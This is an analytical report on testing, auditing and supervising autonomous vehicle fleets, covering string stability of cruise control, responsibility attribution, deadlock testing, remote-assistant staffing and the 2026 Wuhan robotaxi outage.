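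Suppose the junction jams only if at least two of three cars wait, the desk is slow, the signals are dark, and the dispatcher has sent all three cars to the same place. All of this happened. The table shows each player's share of responsibility as the analyst counts more players and treats everything else as given.

| Players counted | Three cars together | Desk | Signals | Dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
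| Cars only | 100% | | | |
| Cars and desk | 50% | 50% | | |
| Cars, desk and signals | 30% | 35% | 35% | |
| Cars, desk, signals and dispatcher | 20% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

The cars' combined share of responsibility falls from all of it to a fifth across the rows, even though the event is the same in each. The desk gets a larger share than any single car because the jam requires a slow desk but could still happen if any one car were absent.

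How the analyst groups the players also changes the result. In the last row, the cars, the desk and the dispatcher, all run by one company, have a combined share of 73.3%. If the analyst treats that company as one player and the signals as another, each gets 50%, because the jam needed both. If the analyst then splits the signals into the substation fire, the power company's response and the lack of backup batteries, and the jam needed all three, the car company's share drops to 25%.

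A company that pays according to its share of responsibility would have a reason to argue for the grouping that lowers its share, and it might also change how its cars drive. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that weigh their Shapley share of responsibility against their expected reward, and calculate equilibria, in which no agent would gain by changing its strategy alone. Counting responsibility against reward could encourage safer driving, but a company could also lower its share by making its cars less helpful in situations where other companies' cars are likely to make mistakes.

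An auditor should therefore settle the list of players before calculating anything, and preferably include every party that could have prevented the outcome. It also helps to publish the underlying results, such as "with enough staff, the junction would have cleared". That statement is more useful to a regulator than a figure of 26.7%, and it remains true whichever other parties the analyst includes.

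### How investigators and courts treat several causes

Crash investigators generally identify causes without calculating each party's share of responsibility. The US National Transportation Safety Board determines a probable cause, lists contributing factors and recommends changes. It does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how investigators can identify many causes without calculating each party's share of the responsibility. An Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of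 its drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Each of these factors suggests a different change to prevent similar crashes.

Criminal law produced a much narrower answer. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Civil courts in the United States usually start with the "but for" test, and they have long known that it fails when there were more causes than were needed to produce the harm. In the classic case, two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats each fire as a cause. It also has an example very like the three waiting cars, in which three people lean on a parked car and it goes over the edge. Any two of them would have been enough, but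 the Restatement counts all three as causes.

Liability requires more than causation. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must also show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, and that the conduct was careless because it risked that kind of harm. In the U-turn crash, a motorcyclist who was riding lawfully and had no time to react would probably owe nothing, despite a causal share of one half, since drivers making a U-turn generally have to yield. If the motorcyclist had been speeding, a jury might divide the fault between both parties, weighing how careless each was and how strongly each contributed.

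Responsibility often also depends on what a party could foresee, and causal methods can help take this into account. In the hospital example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, the clinician could be expected to predict how a treatment would affect the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI would respond to the treatment. Leaving out the effect that passed through the AI would reduce the clinician's blame from 100% to 73.5%. Similarly, a robotaxi company should be able to predict how its own cars will react when one of them stops, but it has less reason to know how a competitor's cars will react.

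Dividing responsibility does not by itself settle who pays. Under some rules, an injured person can collect the full amount from any one of several liable parties, which must then recover the others' shares from them. California applies this rule to economic losses such as medical bills, but makes each party pay only its own percentage of damages for pain and suffering.

Within a single company's fleet, dividing responsibility among the cars, desk and dispatcher may hardly affect compensation, since the company is usually liable for its employees' mistakes as well as its own. The division still helps decide what to repair. In a deadlock between companies, like the one in Austin, it could also determine who pays.

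## Testing group behaviour without opening the controllers

Replaying a failure and dividing responsibility for it usually require software that companies rarely hand over. An auditor can instead put the vehicles together, disturb them and measure what the group does, without having to explain any vehicle's decision. The auditor sets a limit in advance, such as "a line of ten cars must not make a small slowdown bigger", and the group passes or fails.

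Supporters of this approach point out that it works on secret software and on cars from different companies, and that the same test still applies after a software update. Outsiders can also run it. Czech Technical University's *AA4CC team experimented with several commercial cars with adaptive cruise control systems* (2019) describes how researchers publicly recruited car owners for a test. A few hours of driving in a line up and down a 2 km airport taxiway were enough to show that the line amplified disturbances.

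When a group fails such a test, the manufacturer can look for the cause in its software. This answers the usual objection that the test shows that something fails but not why, which an engineer must know to repair the fault. Regulators similarly limit a vehicle's stopping distance without asking how its brakes work. A tester can also narrow down the cause from outside by changing one condition at a time.

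This reply is convincing for approving vehicles, but less so for investigating an accident, where people want to know the cause. The objection also applies to tests that a group passes. If testers don't know why the group behaved well, they can't tell whether it will do so on a different road.

### String stability

The best-developed test of this kind concerns a line of cars in one lane. A line is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes back from car to car. Let $A_i$ be the size of the disturbance at car $i$, meaning how far its speed departs from the steady speed. The gain of car $i$ is

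$$G_i = \frac{A_i}{A_{i-1}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A_n = A_0 \times G_1 \times G_2 \times \dots \times G_n$$

Suppose the leader's speed wobbles by 2 km/h and every following car has a gain of 1.1. The first follower wobbles by 2.2 km/h, which its passengers would hardly notice. The tenth wobbles by 2 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2 km/h, and the twentieth by 13.5 km/h. With a gain of 0.9, the tenth follower would wobble by only 0.7 km/h.

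A test of one car behind a steady leader won't reveal whether a line of cars amplifies disturbances. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) distinguishes string stability from local stability. A car is locally stable if it settles back to its proper speed and distance when the car ahead drives steadily, but it can still pass on every disturbance slightly enlarged.

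The gain also depends on how quickly the leader's speed changes. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found that a string-unstable car can still damp some disturbances in a line of moderate length (*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, 2019). A tester who tries only one kind of disturbance may therefore pass an unstable car.

A simple model shows what determines the result. Suppose a car sets its acceleration by the rule

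$$\text{acceleration} = k_1\,(s - \eta - T v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v)$$

Here $v$ is its speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $\eta$ the gap it would keep at a standstill. $T$ is the time gap, the number of seconds it tries to stay behind. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly it corrects its distance and its speed. If the car reacts without delay, the general condition that Korbmacher and colleagues give for string stability becomes

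$$k_1 T^2 + 2 k_2 T \ge 2$$

A car can meet this condition by reacting more strongly or by keeping further back. Strong reactions are uncomfortable for passengers, and longer gaps take up more road space.

### Tests of commercial cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it when the car ahead is slower. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two makers without seeing any of the code. They recorded the speed and position of each car as it followed another, over more than 1,200 miles in total. They then added a reaction delay to the mathematical model and found the constants that made it best match the recordings.

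All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings. With the published constants, the simplified condition above gives values between 0.30 and 0.89, but stability requires at least 2. One sedan kept a time gap of 0.8 seconds at its shortest setting. With the same constants, it would have needed a gap of about 2.5 seconds to be string stable, even without any delay.

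The team then put seven cars of the same model as that sedan behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front. The last slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, and the driver had to take over. (Korbmacher and colleagues give the final disturbance as 19 mph, but that is the increase over the original 6 mph.) The slowdown grew from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars, an average factor of about 1.23 per car. The model fitted to two-car tests had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph, so such models can understate how much a slowdown grows along a line of cars.

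*Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) reports a bigger test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which ten cars of different brands followed a leader on a Hungarian proving ground. On a nearly flat circular track, with adaptive cruise control set to short gaps, a disturbance more than doubled between the second car and the last. With long gaps, it shrank almost to half.

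On a hilly, winding course, the line was unstable at every gap setting. The leader held a steady 30 km/h and nobody disturbed it on purpose, but the followers slowed where the road changed from downhill to uphill. In one run with short gaps, the first follower slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. A tester who used only the flat track would have approved the long-gap setting.

Longer gaps let fewer cars through. In the Hungarian tests, only the short-gap lines carried about as much traffic as human drivers do, around 2,000 vehicles an hour, and they lost much of that advantage when disturbed. After a 20 km/h slowdown, flow fell by 407 vehicles an hour with short gaps, 106 with medium gaps and 4 with long ones, though the long-gap lines still let the fewest cars through.

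Ciuffo and colleagues want regulators to require string stability of every automated system sold. No such rule applied to cruise control, because the law treats it as a comfort feature that the driver supervises. A later paper from the same centre, *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024), reports that current cars may fail even a simpler stability test. These results do not automatically apply to robotaxis, which use different software, but stability testing would also work on them.

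Whether people do better is less clear. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 25 people drive in a line, and the disturbances died out. When they simulated a line of identical cruise controls, using constants from the earlier American tests, six stop-and-go waves formed. They suggest that people damp waves by varying their time gap with speed, and that uniform software loses this benefit.

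That comparison is between real people and simulated cars. Uniformity can't be the whole explanation either, since the ten cars in Hungary came from different brands and still amplified disturbances. Human drivers also cause waves. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which 22 people drove around a circular track with no obstacles, and small fluctuations in their driving caused a jam.

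### Using a few cars to calm the rest

The same arithmetic suggests that a few well-designed cars could steady the rest of the traffic. If 19 drivers each have a gain of 1.05, a disturbance grows about 2.5 times along the line. If one automated car that passes on only 40% of what reaches it joins them, the overall gain falls to 2.5 × 0.4, or about 1, so the disturbance ends roughly the same size as it began.

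*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes an experiment on a circular track that tested this. A wave appeared and became steady after about 90 seconds. When the researchers switched on one car's automatic control, the wave soon disappeared, and when they switched it off again, the wave came back. Switching the control on and off gave good evidence that it stopped the wave, and the researchers did not need to explain any driver's behaviour.

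The CIRCLES project, run by several American universities, tested the idea on a public motorway. In November 2022, it put 100 Nissan Rogues with specially designed cruise control on Interstate 24 near Nashville for five days, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. The cars made up roughly 5% of the traffic. Roadside cameras tracked every vehicle, so the researchers could measure the effect on drivers outside the project.

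According to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* project page, the cars smoothed the waves and reduced fuel use for everyone, but the page gives no figures. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car in one of the four lanes reduced speed oscillations and the differences in speed between vehicles. This is encouraging, but tests on an open motorway are harder to interpret than tests on a circular track because motorway traffic changes by the minute for other reasons.

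Simulations give more precise numbers but rest on more assumptions. In *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025), three automated cars in a simulated line of 20 cut total fuel use by 24%. The leader followed speeds recorded on the same motorway, but all 17 human drivers were modelled with the same formula, which amplifies waves. Real drivers also change lanes, and they are more likely to cut in front of a car that keeps a long gap.

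### Fleets that learn their routes

Cars can also affect each other without meeting, through the routes they choose. Suppose 1,000 cars cross a city each morning. The direct road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, and the bypass always takes 25 minutes. Of the 700 human drivers, 500 take the direct road out of habit and 200 take the bypass. The other 300 cars belong to one fleet.

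| What the fleet does | Direct road | Fleet average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 take the direct road | 26 min | 26.0 min | 25.7 min |
| All 300 take the bypass | 20 min | 25.0 min | 21.4 min |
| 125 direct, 175 bypass | 22.5 min | 24.0 min | 23.2 min |

If every fleet car picks whichever route was faster yesterday, the whole fleet will switch back and forth and be on the slower route every day. Each car's choice would look sensible in its own log. The split in the last row is best for the fleet, but it makes the human drivers' trips almost two minutes longer than if the fleet used only the bypass.

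In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), Akman, Psarou, Kucharski and colleagues let simulated human drivers settle on their routes, then replaced a third of them with automated cars that learned routes by trial and reward. They gave the cars one of six goals, including selfish, altruistic and malicious ones. The automated cars cut their travel times by up to 5%, and the effect on human drivers depended on the goal. Whenever the goal was self-serving, the automated cars had shorter travel times than the human drivers.

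Learning can also go badly for everybody. In a position paper from the same year, *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*, Psarou and colleagues report that even in trivial networks, standard learning methods often failed to settle on the best routes or took a very long time to do so. If a fleet learned this way on real streets, its experiments would affect residents. In the group's later benchmark, *URB*, which covers 29 real road networks, the learning methods rarely beat the simulated human drivers.

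These results depend on how the simulated human drivers choose routes, and nobody can model real drivers' choices accurately. A city could still run the test without a simulator or the fleet's software, by comparing travel times before and after a fleet changes its routing. It would need comparison roads that the fleet doesn't use, because travel times also change with the season and roadworks.

### Deadlock and chains of yielding

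A group of cars is in deadlock when they wait for one another in a loop. If car A waits for B, B for C, and C for A, none of them can ever go. In a chain of yielding, several cars wait for others, but the car at the front can still move and eventually release the rest. An observer can tell the two apart by drawing an arrow from each stopped car to the car in its way and checking for a loop.

Safety tests can miss both, since stationary cars don't collide. *CoopDistill* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of coordinating connected cars in simulated scenes with 6 to 12 vehicles, some of them human-driven. Each method was tested in 480 scenes per road type. A run succeeded only if every vehicle got through in time without a collision or an impossible manoeuvre. The table shows four of the methods.

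| Method | Roundabout success | Junction success | Runs with a collision involving a connected car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 47.9% | 60.0% | None |
| Potential game | 71.7% | 86.9% | None |
| Ordinary multi-agent learning | 97.1% | 78.5% | 0.8% at the junction |
| *CoopDistill* | 98.8% | 89.0% | None |

An audit that counted only collisions would give the first-come, first-served rule a perfect score, even though the rule failed to clear the roundabout in more than half the runs.

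The potential game plans accelerations so that no car could improve its own score by changing its plan alone. This does not guarantee good behaviour. In one junction scene, seven vehicles moved in, yielded to each other and got stuck. The method keeps every car on a fixed path, so it can adjust only the timing of their movements. *CoopDistill* also lets cars shift sideways to make room. In the roundabout, the potential game's success rate fell as more of the vehicles used it, so a test with only a few connected cars would have overstated its performance.

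Random testing finds rare deadlocks slowly. If one scene in 10,000 ends in deadlock, 1,000 random scenes will miss it about 90% of the time. Scenario search looks for trouble deliberately:

1. Run a batch of varied scenes.
2. Rank them by how badly they went, for example by total waiting time.
3. Make small changes to the worst ones, such as moving a car's arrival by half a second, and run them again.
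4. Repeat until a deadlock appears or the budget runs out.

Fang and colleagues use a ranking like this for training. They ran 120 scenes with the potential game, ranked them with collisions first, then unfinished runs, then long delays, and kept the worst 32 for extra training. An auditor could use the same ranking to choose test scenes. Failures are much more common in these scenes than on the road, so an auditor can report that a deadlock is possible but can't use the failure rate to estimate how often one will happen.

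Unlike search, formal verification can sometimes prove that no deadlock exists, because it checks every situation that a set of rules allows. It suits platoons because their vehicles join, leave and change places by fixed procedures. If each of eight trucks can be in one of six modes, such as "asking to join" or "opening a gap", a computer can check all 6⁸ combinations, about 1.7 million. With 16 trucks, the number of combinations rises to about 2.8 trillion.

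Suppose truck 3 wants to leave a platoon and asks the leader for permission. The leader handles one manoeuvre at a time and is waiting for truck 5 to finish joining, but truck 5 is waiting for the space that truck 3 will leave. A road test would reveal this loop only if both requests came at the wrong moment, but a full check will always find it. The check needs two kinds of rule: "no truck moves in before the leader agrees" and "every request eventually gets an answer". The second is needed because a platoon in which no truck ever moves would satisfy the first.

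Unlike pure outside testing, verification requires someone to supply the decision rules, though not to explain them. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2017), Kamali and colleagues checked the actual decision code of a single vehicle with one tool. Because that tool could not handle a full platoon, they used another to check a simplified model of the whole platoon. The result depends on how accurately the simplified model represents real conditions. For example, if every message arrives in the model, the proof does not cover a tunnel where the radio fails.

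### Why 829 cars can count as ten

Any test of a group also has to deal with the fact that cars in the same event are not independent trials. Robotaxis with the same software tend to stall together, so a second stall adds little information. Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if one car's result reveals nothing about another's and 1 if all the cars always do the same thing. For $n$ cars in one event, the effective sample size is

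$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The San Francisco blackout involved 829 Waymos. Nobody has published the correlation between them, $\rho$, but if it was 0.1, the effective sample size is 829 ÷ (1 + 828 × 0.1), or about 10. Adding cars would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is also 10 here. An auditor who treated the 829 cars as independent would report a margin of error about nine times too small.

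Correlation also makes bad evenings worse without changing the average. Suppose each of the 829 cars has a 1% chance of getting stuck on a given evening, so that about eight get stuck on average. If the cars are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, and an evening with 50 stuck cars is practically impossible. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 26, and 50 stuck cars would not be very surprising. The average doesn't show this risk, but a city's fire department needs to plan for it.

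Companies often support safety claims with miles driven. If a fleet drives $n$ independent miles without a certain kind of crash, an auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of such crashes is below about $3/n$ per mile. Serious crashes are rare, so a useful bound on their rate requires a lot of driving. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) cites an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that adequate confidence would require billions of kilometres.

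Treating miles as independent is reasonable for most crashes, since a crash in one district on Monday has little to do with a crash in another on Friday. The assumption fails for events that affect the whole fleet at once. A hundred million miles might include only three citywide blackouts. If the fleet got through all three without a jam, the chance of a jam in the next one could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 5% would take 59 blackouts without a jam. No city will have that many, so the evidence has to come from simulations and staged exercises.

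Mileage also becomes weaker evidence when the software changes. Waymo's school-bus fault came with a new software version, so no number of miles on the previous version could have revealed it. An auditor should ask how many separate events and software versions a claim is based on, as well as how many miles. When calculating a margin of error, the auditor should resample whole events instead of individual cars.

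### Who gets a car, and how soon

A fleet can drive safely and still serve some districts badly, even without any rule about districts. A dispatcher that sends empty cars wherever the next ride is most likely will favour busy areas. Waits then grow elsewhere, some people there stop requesting rides, and recorded demand falls, so the dispatcher sends even fewer cars.

If free cars are scattered at random with density $\lambda$ per square kilometre, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is $1/(2\sqrt{\lambda})$ kilometres. With four free cars per square kilometre, the distance is 250 metres, and with one it is 500 metres. A district with a quarter the density of free cars therefore has about twice the wait, so comparing densities exaggerates the difference that riders experience.

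Counting only completed rides understates the waits people are offered. Suppose 100 people in a district request a car. Sixty ride after waiting eight minutes, and 40 give up when the app quotes 20 minutes. The company can truthfully report an average wait of eight minutes, but the average offered to everyone who asked was 12.8. An audit therefore needs data on abandoned requests as well as completed rides.

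Outsiders can collect this evidence. For *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies* (2016), Ge, Knittel and colleagues sent research assistants on nearly 1,500 ride-hailing trips in Seattle and Boston. In Seattle, Black riders waited up to 35% longer than white riders. Those cars had human drivers who could choose their passengers, so a disparity in a robotaxi fleet would have a different cause. But outsiders could use the same method without access to the dispatcher.

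For robotaxis, testers could request quotes at the same moment from matched addresses in different districts and repeat this over several weeks. They should choose the addresses and the largest acceptable difference beforehand. Quotes from the same evening all depend on the same fleet, so 500 quotes over two evenings are weaker evidence than 100 quotes over 50 evenings. Testers also need to compare districts of similar density, since some of the difference may reflect how far apart people live. Whether a company should have to make up that part of the difference is a political question.

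## Supervising a fleet while it runs

A fleet that has passed its tests can still run into situations nobody tested for, so people have to watch it while it drives. Unlike a remote assistant, who helps one car at a time, a fleet supervisor has to notice when many cars are getting into trouble together, work out why, and take action that affects all of them.

Robotics researchers distinguish a person *in* the loop, whose approval the machine waits for, from a person *on* the loop, who watches the machine act and steps in when necessary. Robotaxi services have staff in both roles. When a car asks for confirmation at a dark traffic signal, the assistant who responds is in the loop for that crossing, while the manager who can suspend the service is on the loop for the whole fleet.

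### Noticing a group problem and acting on it

Supervisors can spot a group problem more easily from counts than from a wall of camera views, where each stopped car looks like an ordinary stopped car. For example, they can compare the number of cars waiting for help with the number on a normal evening. Waymo's alert for a surge in requests about dead traffic signals works this way.

Someone has to decide how many waiting cars should trigger an alarm. Suppose eight cars are normally waiting at any moment, for unrelated reasons, and a computer checks the number every minute. An alarm set at 17 cars would go off by chance about five times a day, and staff would soon ignore it. Set at 20, it would go off by chance about once every three days. The higher setting would delay the alarm slightly in a real emergency, but a jam like the one in the blackout would pass 20 quickly. A separate alarm for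 small areas would help, since six cars waiting at one junction may be more urgent than 20 spread over a city.

After the alarm, the supervisor needs only enough understanding to choose an action, not a full causal analysis. A quick way to get that understanding is to check what the stopped cars have in common.

| What the stopped cars share | Likely problem | Action on the group |
|---|---|---|
| One area | Power cut, flood or crowd | Send no new trips there and route other cars around it |
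| One software version, in many areas | Faulty update | Stop installing it and take the cars that have it out of service |
| A long wait for answers | Too few assistants | Add staff and put fewer cars on the road |
| No connection | Network or cloud failure | Send crews, because commands may not arrive |

All of these actions have limits. Pausing dispatch leaves stuck cars where they are, as it did in the blackout. Replacing software mid-trip is risky, so halting a version usually means letting each car finish its trip and park.

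Ordering every car to stop at once is the most dangerous option. An emergency stop makes sense for a factory robot, which is usually safe once it is still, but a car that halts in a traffic lane is a hazard. A "stop" command should normally tell the cars to take no more riders, shorten trips where possible and park out of traffic.

### Explaining several drones to one person

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studies how much explanation a supervisor can absorb when several drones act at once. The drones search for missing people and change their own behaviour, for example by flying lower and slower in mist. The supervisor sees a map, the drones' video and a message whenever a drone acts on its own.

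They first showed a prototype to 26 students, 83% of whom couldn't understand or check all the events that happened at the same time. The researchers then made four changes:

- Each drone's event and response appeared together as a short label beside it on the map.
- The longer explanation appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low.
- That longer explanation included the video frames behind the decision, so people didn't have to look elsewhere.
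- A blinking icon marked a drone that needed manual control.

In the main study, 78 online workers with no drone experience each watched one of five recorded missions lasting about 90 seconds. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. After a drone had explained itself, the researchers froze the video and asked participants what was going on. The table gives the online workers' results. The workload scores come from a NASA questionnaire, where a higher score means a harder task.

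| Mission | Mission status perceived correctly | Median workload |
|---|---|---|
| One event, drone wrong | 23% | 66.0 |
| One event, drone right | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| Two events, one drone wrong, short explanations | 39.5% | 86.0 |
| Two events, one drone wrong, detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| Two events, both drones right | 49% | 74.0 |

When there were two events, 64% of people given short explanations understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those given detailed explanations. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detail made things worse. That is plausible, but the 78 participants were split across five missions, so each mission probably had about 16 viewers, and the 16-point gap amounts to two or three people. Median workload was also slightly higher with the shorter explanations, so they didn't make the task feel easier.

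The detailed version also seems to have drawn attention to the wrong event. In that mission, 87% of viewers noticed a report of mist, which was false, but only 25% recognised that another drone had switched from searching to tracking because it had found a person. (It is hard to see how 48% could have understood both responses if only 25% recognised this one.)

The blinking icon worked better. An alert that calls for one action is easier to use than a paragraph of reasons. In the last mission, when one drone couldn't return to its launch point and requested help, six of the seven experienced participants noticed and said they would have taken control.

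People also tended to believe the drones. In the first mission, a drone mistook an object for a person, and five of the seven experienced participants accepted the identification. This is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over contrary evidence. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang write that explanations made the bias worse, but every group saw explanations of some kind, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the drone's mistake.

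It did show that online workers checked less thoroughly when there was more to check. More than 80% looked at the drone's video, or said they wanted to, when there was one event, but only about 20% looked at both drones' videos when there were two. A supervisor of several hundred robotaxis will check an even smaller share. Showing details only when a machine's confidence is low has a related weakness, because it hides them when the machine is wrong but its confidence is high.

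### What experts would ask a swarm

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through local interactions, without a central plan. In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) asked 26 swarm specialists to imagine drones searching for survivors after a hurricane. In one scenario the swarm suddenly stopped, and in another it missed some casualties. The specialists suggested explanations for each failure and wrote the questions they would ask to investigate it.

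| Subject | Times in explanations | Times in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the robots | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 |
| Division of tasks | 14 | 8 |
| Design of the swarm | 5 | 6 |

The most common questions were about the group, such as how many robots had detected a casualty. A robotaxi supervisor could ask the same kind of question. A road is more likely to be closed if 12 cars report it than if one does, but the reports are not independent if the cars run the same software, because they may all make the same mistake.

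The specialists often blamed communication but seldom asked about it, so a display that answered only their most frequent questions might omit one of the causes they considered most likely. But the specialists were giving opinions about invented scenes, and nobody tested whether answering their questions helped an operator.

### A full explanation or a usable one

One of the specialists told Naiseh and colleagues that reading an explanation in an emergency could delay the operator's reaction. Others said the problem grows with the size of the swarm. If 100 cars each send a message that takes ten seconds to read, the operator needs almost 17 minutes to read them all, and many will be out of date by then.

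In *Towards Explainability for a Civilian UAV Fleet Management using an Agent-based Approach*, Mualla, Najjar and colleagues (2019) proposed putting a software assistant between the drones and the operator. The drones send it all their explanations, and it passes on the most important ones, though the operator can still open the rest. They planned to compare no explanations, full explanations and filtered ones while participants also did a tedious spreadsheet task, to see how much attention the drones took up.

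According to Naiseh and colleagues, a later experiment by Mualla's group compared the three versions and found that people preferred the filtered explanations, which also increased trust and understanding. More trust is a mixed result, given how readily people believed the mistaken drones. In another experiment, 100 participants wanted different views of the swarm, such as a heat map or individual points, for different tasks.

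A filter that evaluates each message separately would be dangerous for a road fleet. "Waiting for an answer" is a minor message when one car sends it, so the filter would discard it, even if 40 more cars sent the same message. The filter should count similar messages before it drops any. The supervisor could then see "41 cars waiting for answers, 30 of them in the Mission District, normally 3", with a map and a button that pauses trips to the area.

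That line leaves out why any particular car stopped, which an investigator will want later. The company can meet both needs by storing the full explanations for investigators and showing the supervisor a few facts. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest a limit of four, because their participants correctly reported about four details on average, however many events there were. A link to one car's camera would let the supervisor check the summary against footage.

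The display also has to show how old its information is. For robotaxis, hiding outdated information completely would be a mistake, although one of the swarm specialists thought it might be better to hide an explanation that no longer matches the state of the swarm. Losing contact with a car is itself information, so "No contact for 40 seconds" is more useful than an empty space or a position that looks current.

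### How many cars one person can support

Suppose a car drives alone for 19.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. One assistant who never rests can support

$$N = 1 + \frac{\text{time without help}}{\text{time with help}} = 1 + \frac{19.5}{0.5} = 40 \text{ cars}$$

Researchers call the number of vehicles one operator can supervise the fan-out. Longer explanations lower it, so the fleet needs more operators, because the time spent helping a vehicle includes reading its explanation. If a longer message adds ten seconds to each request, the fan-out falls from 40 to about 30.

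Few companies have published the figures needed to apply the formula. Cruise told CNBC in November 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and its chief executive said that cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, 20 cars would keep an assistant busy 60% of the time. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any moment, for roughly 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, but the worldwide ratio doesn't show how many assistants were answering requests from cars in San Francisco during the blackout. It also doesn't prove that Waymo was less well staffed than Cruise, since Waymo's cars may need help less often.

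Assistants need some spare capacity because requests arrive unevenly. If each of 20 cars needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others, two or more need it at once about 12% of the time, and a single assistant has to keep at least one waiting. Cars wait less often when assistants are pooled, even at the same ratio of cars to assistants. If ten assistants share 200 cars, more than ten cars need help at once only 4% of the time.

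Pooling works only while the cars need help for unrelated reasons. If a power cut raises each car's need from 3% to 30% of the time, about 60 of the 200 cars will need help at any moment, and the ten assistants will fall behind however well they share the work. A ratio of assistants to cars that is ample on an ordinary evening may therefore be too low in an emergency. A more useful requirement would specify an event, such as losing a quarter of the city's traffic signals, and the longest acceptable wait for help during it.

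Some Chinese cities set ratios of remote safety officers to test and demonstration vehicles, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. Shanghai requires one officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong, requires at least one for every three. At one to three, the 200 cars in the example would have about 67 officers, just enough for the surge. That would be expensive for a service that saves money by not employing drivers.

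Shanghai also requires companies to send someone to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. This is reasonable for one car, but if 100 stop in different places at the same moment, the company would need close to 100 people ready to leave.

The quality of the staff matters as well as their number. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives American companies guidance on training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants. In China, 交通运输部科学研究院's *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范 编制说明* (2025) accompanied an industry standard on how remote safety officers should work in robotaxi demonstrations.

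### When the cars lose contact: Wuhan, 31 March 2026

More staff can't help if the cars can't contact them. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of Chinese technology company Baidu, had its largest driverless operation in Wuhan. On 31 March 2026, many of its cars there stopped in traffic, and police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published 100 days later, gives 80 to 100, on ring roads and other main routes.

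Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos of other vehicles running into the back of some of the stopped cars. Reuters reports that the doors could be opened but that some passengers hesitated to get out, which is understandable on a fast road. One passenger was stuck on an elevated section for nearly two hours.

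Passengers who tried to get help had different experiences. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) retells the account of a rider who saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the rider pressed the SOS button, reached an agent in less than 20 seconds, was told that the network had failed, and got out. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes another rider who pressed the button several times and was cut off each time, then needed more than 20 calls to get through by phone. An overloaded help desk could explain both accounts, but so could a partial network failure.

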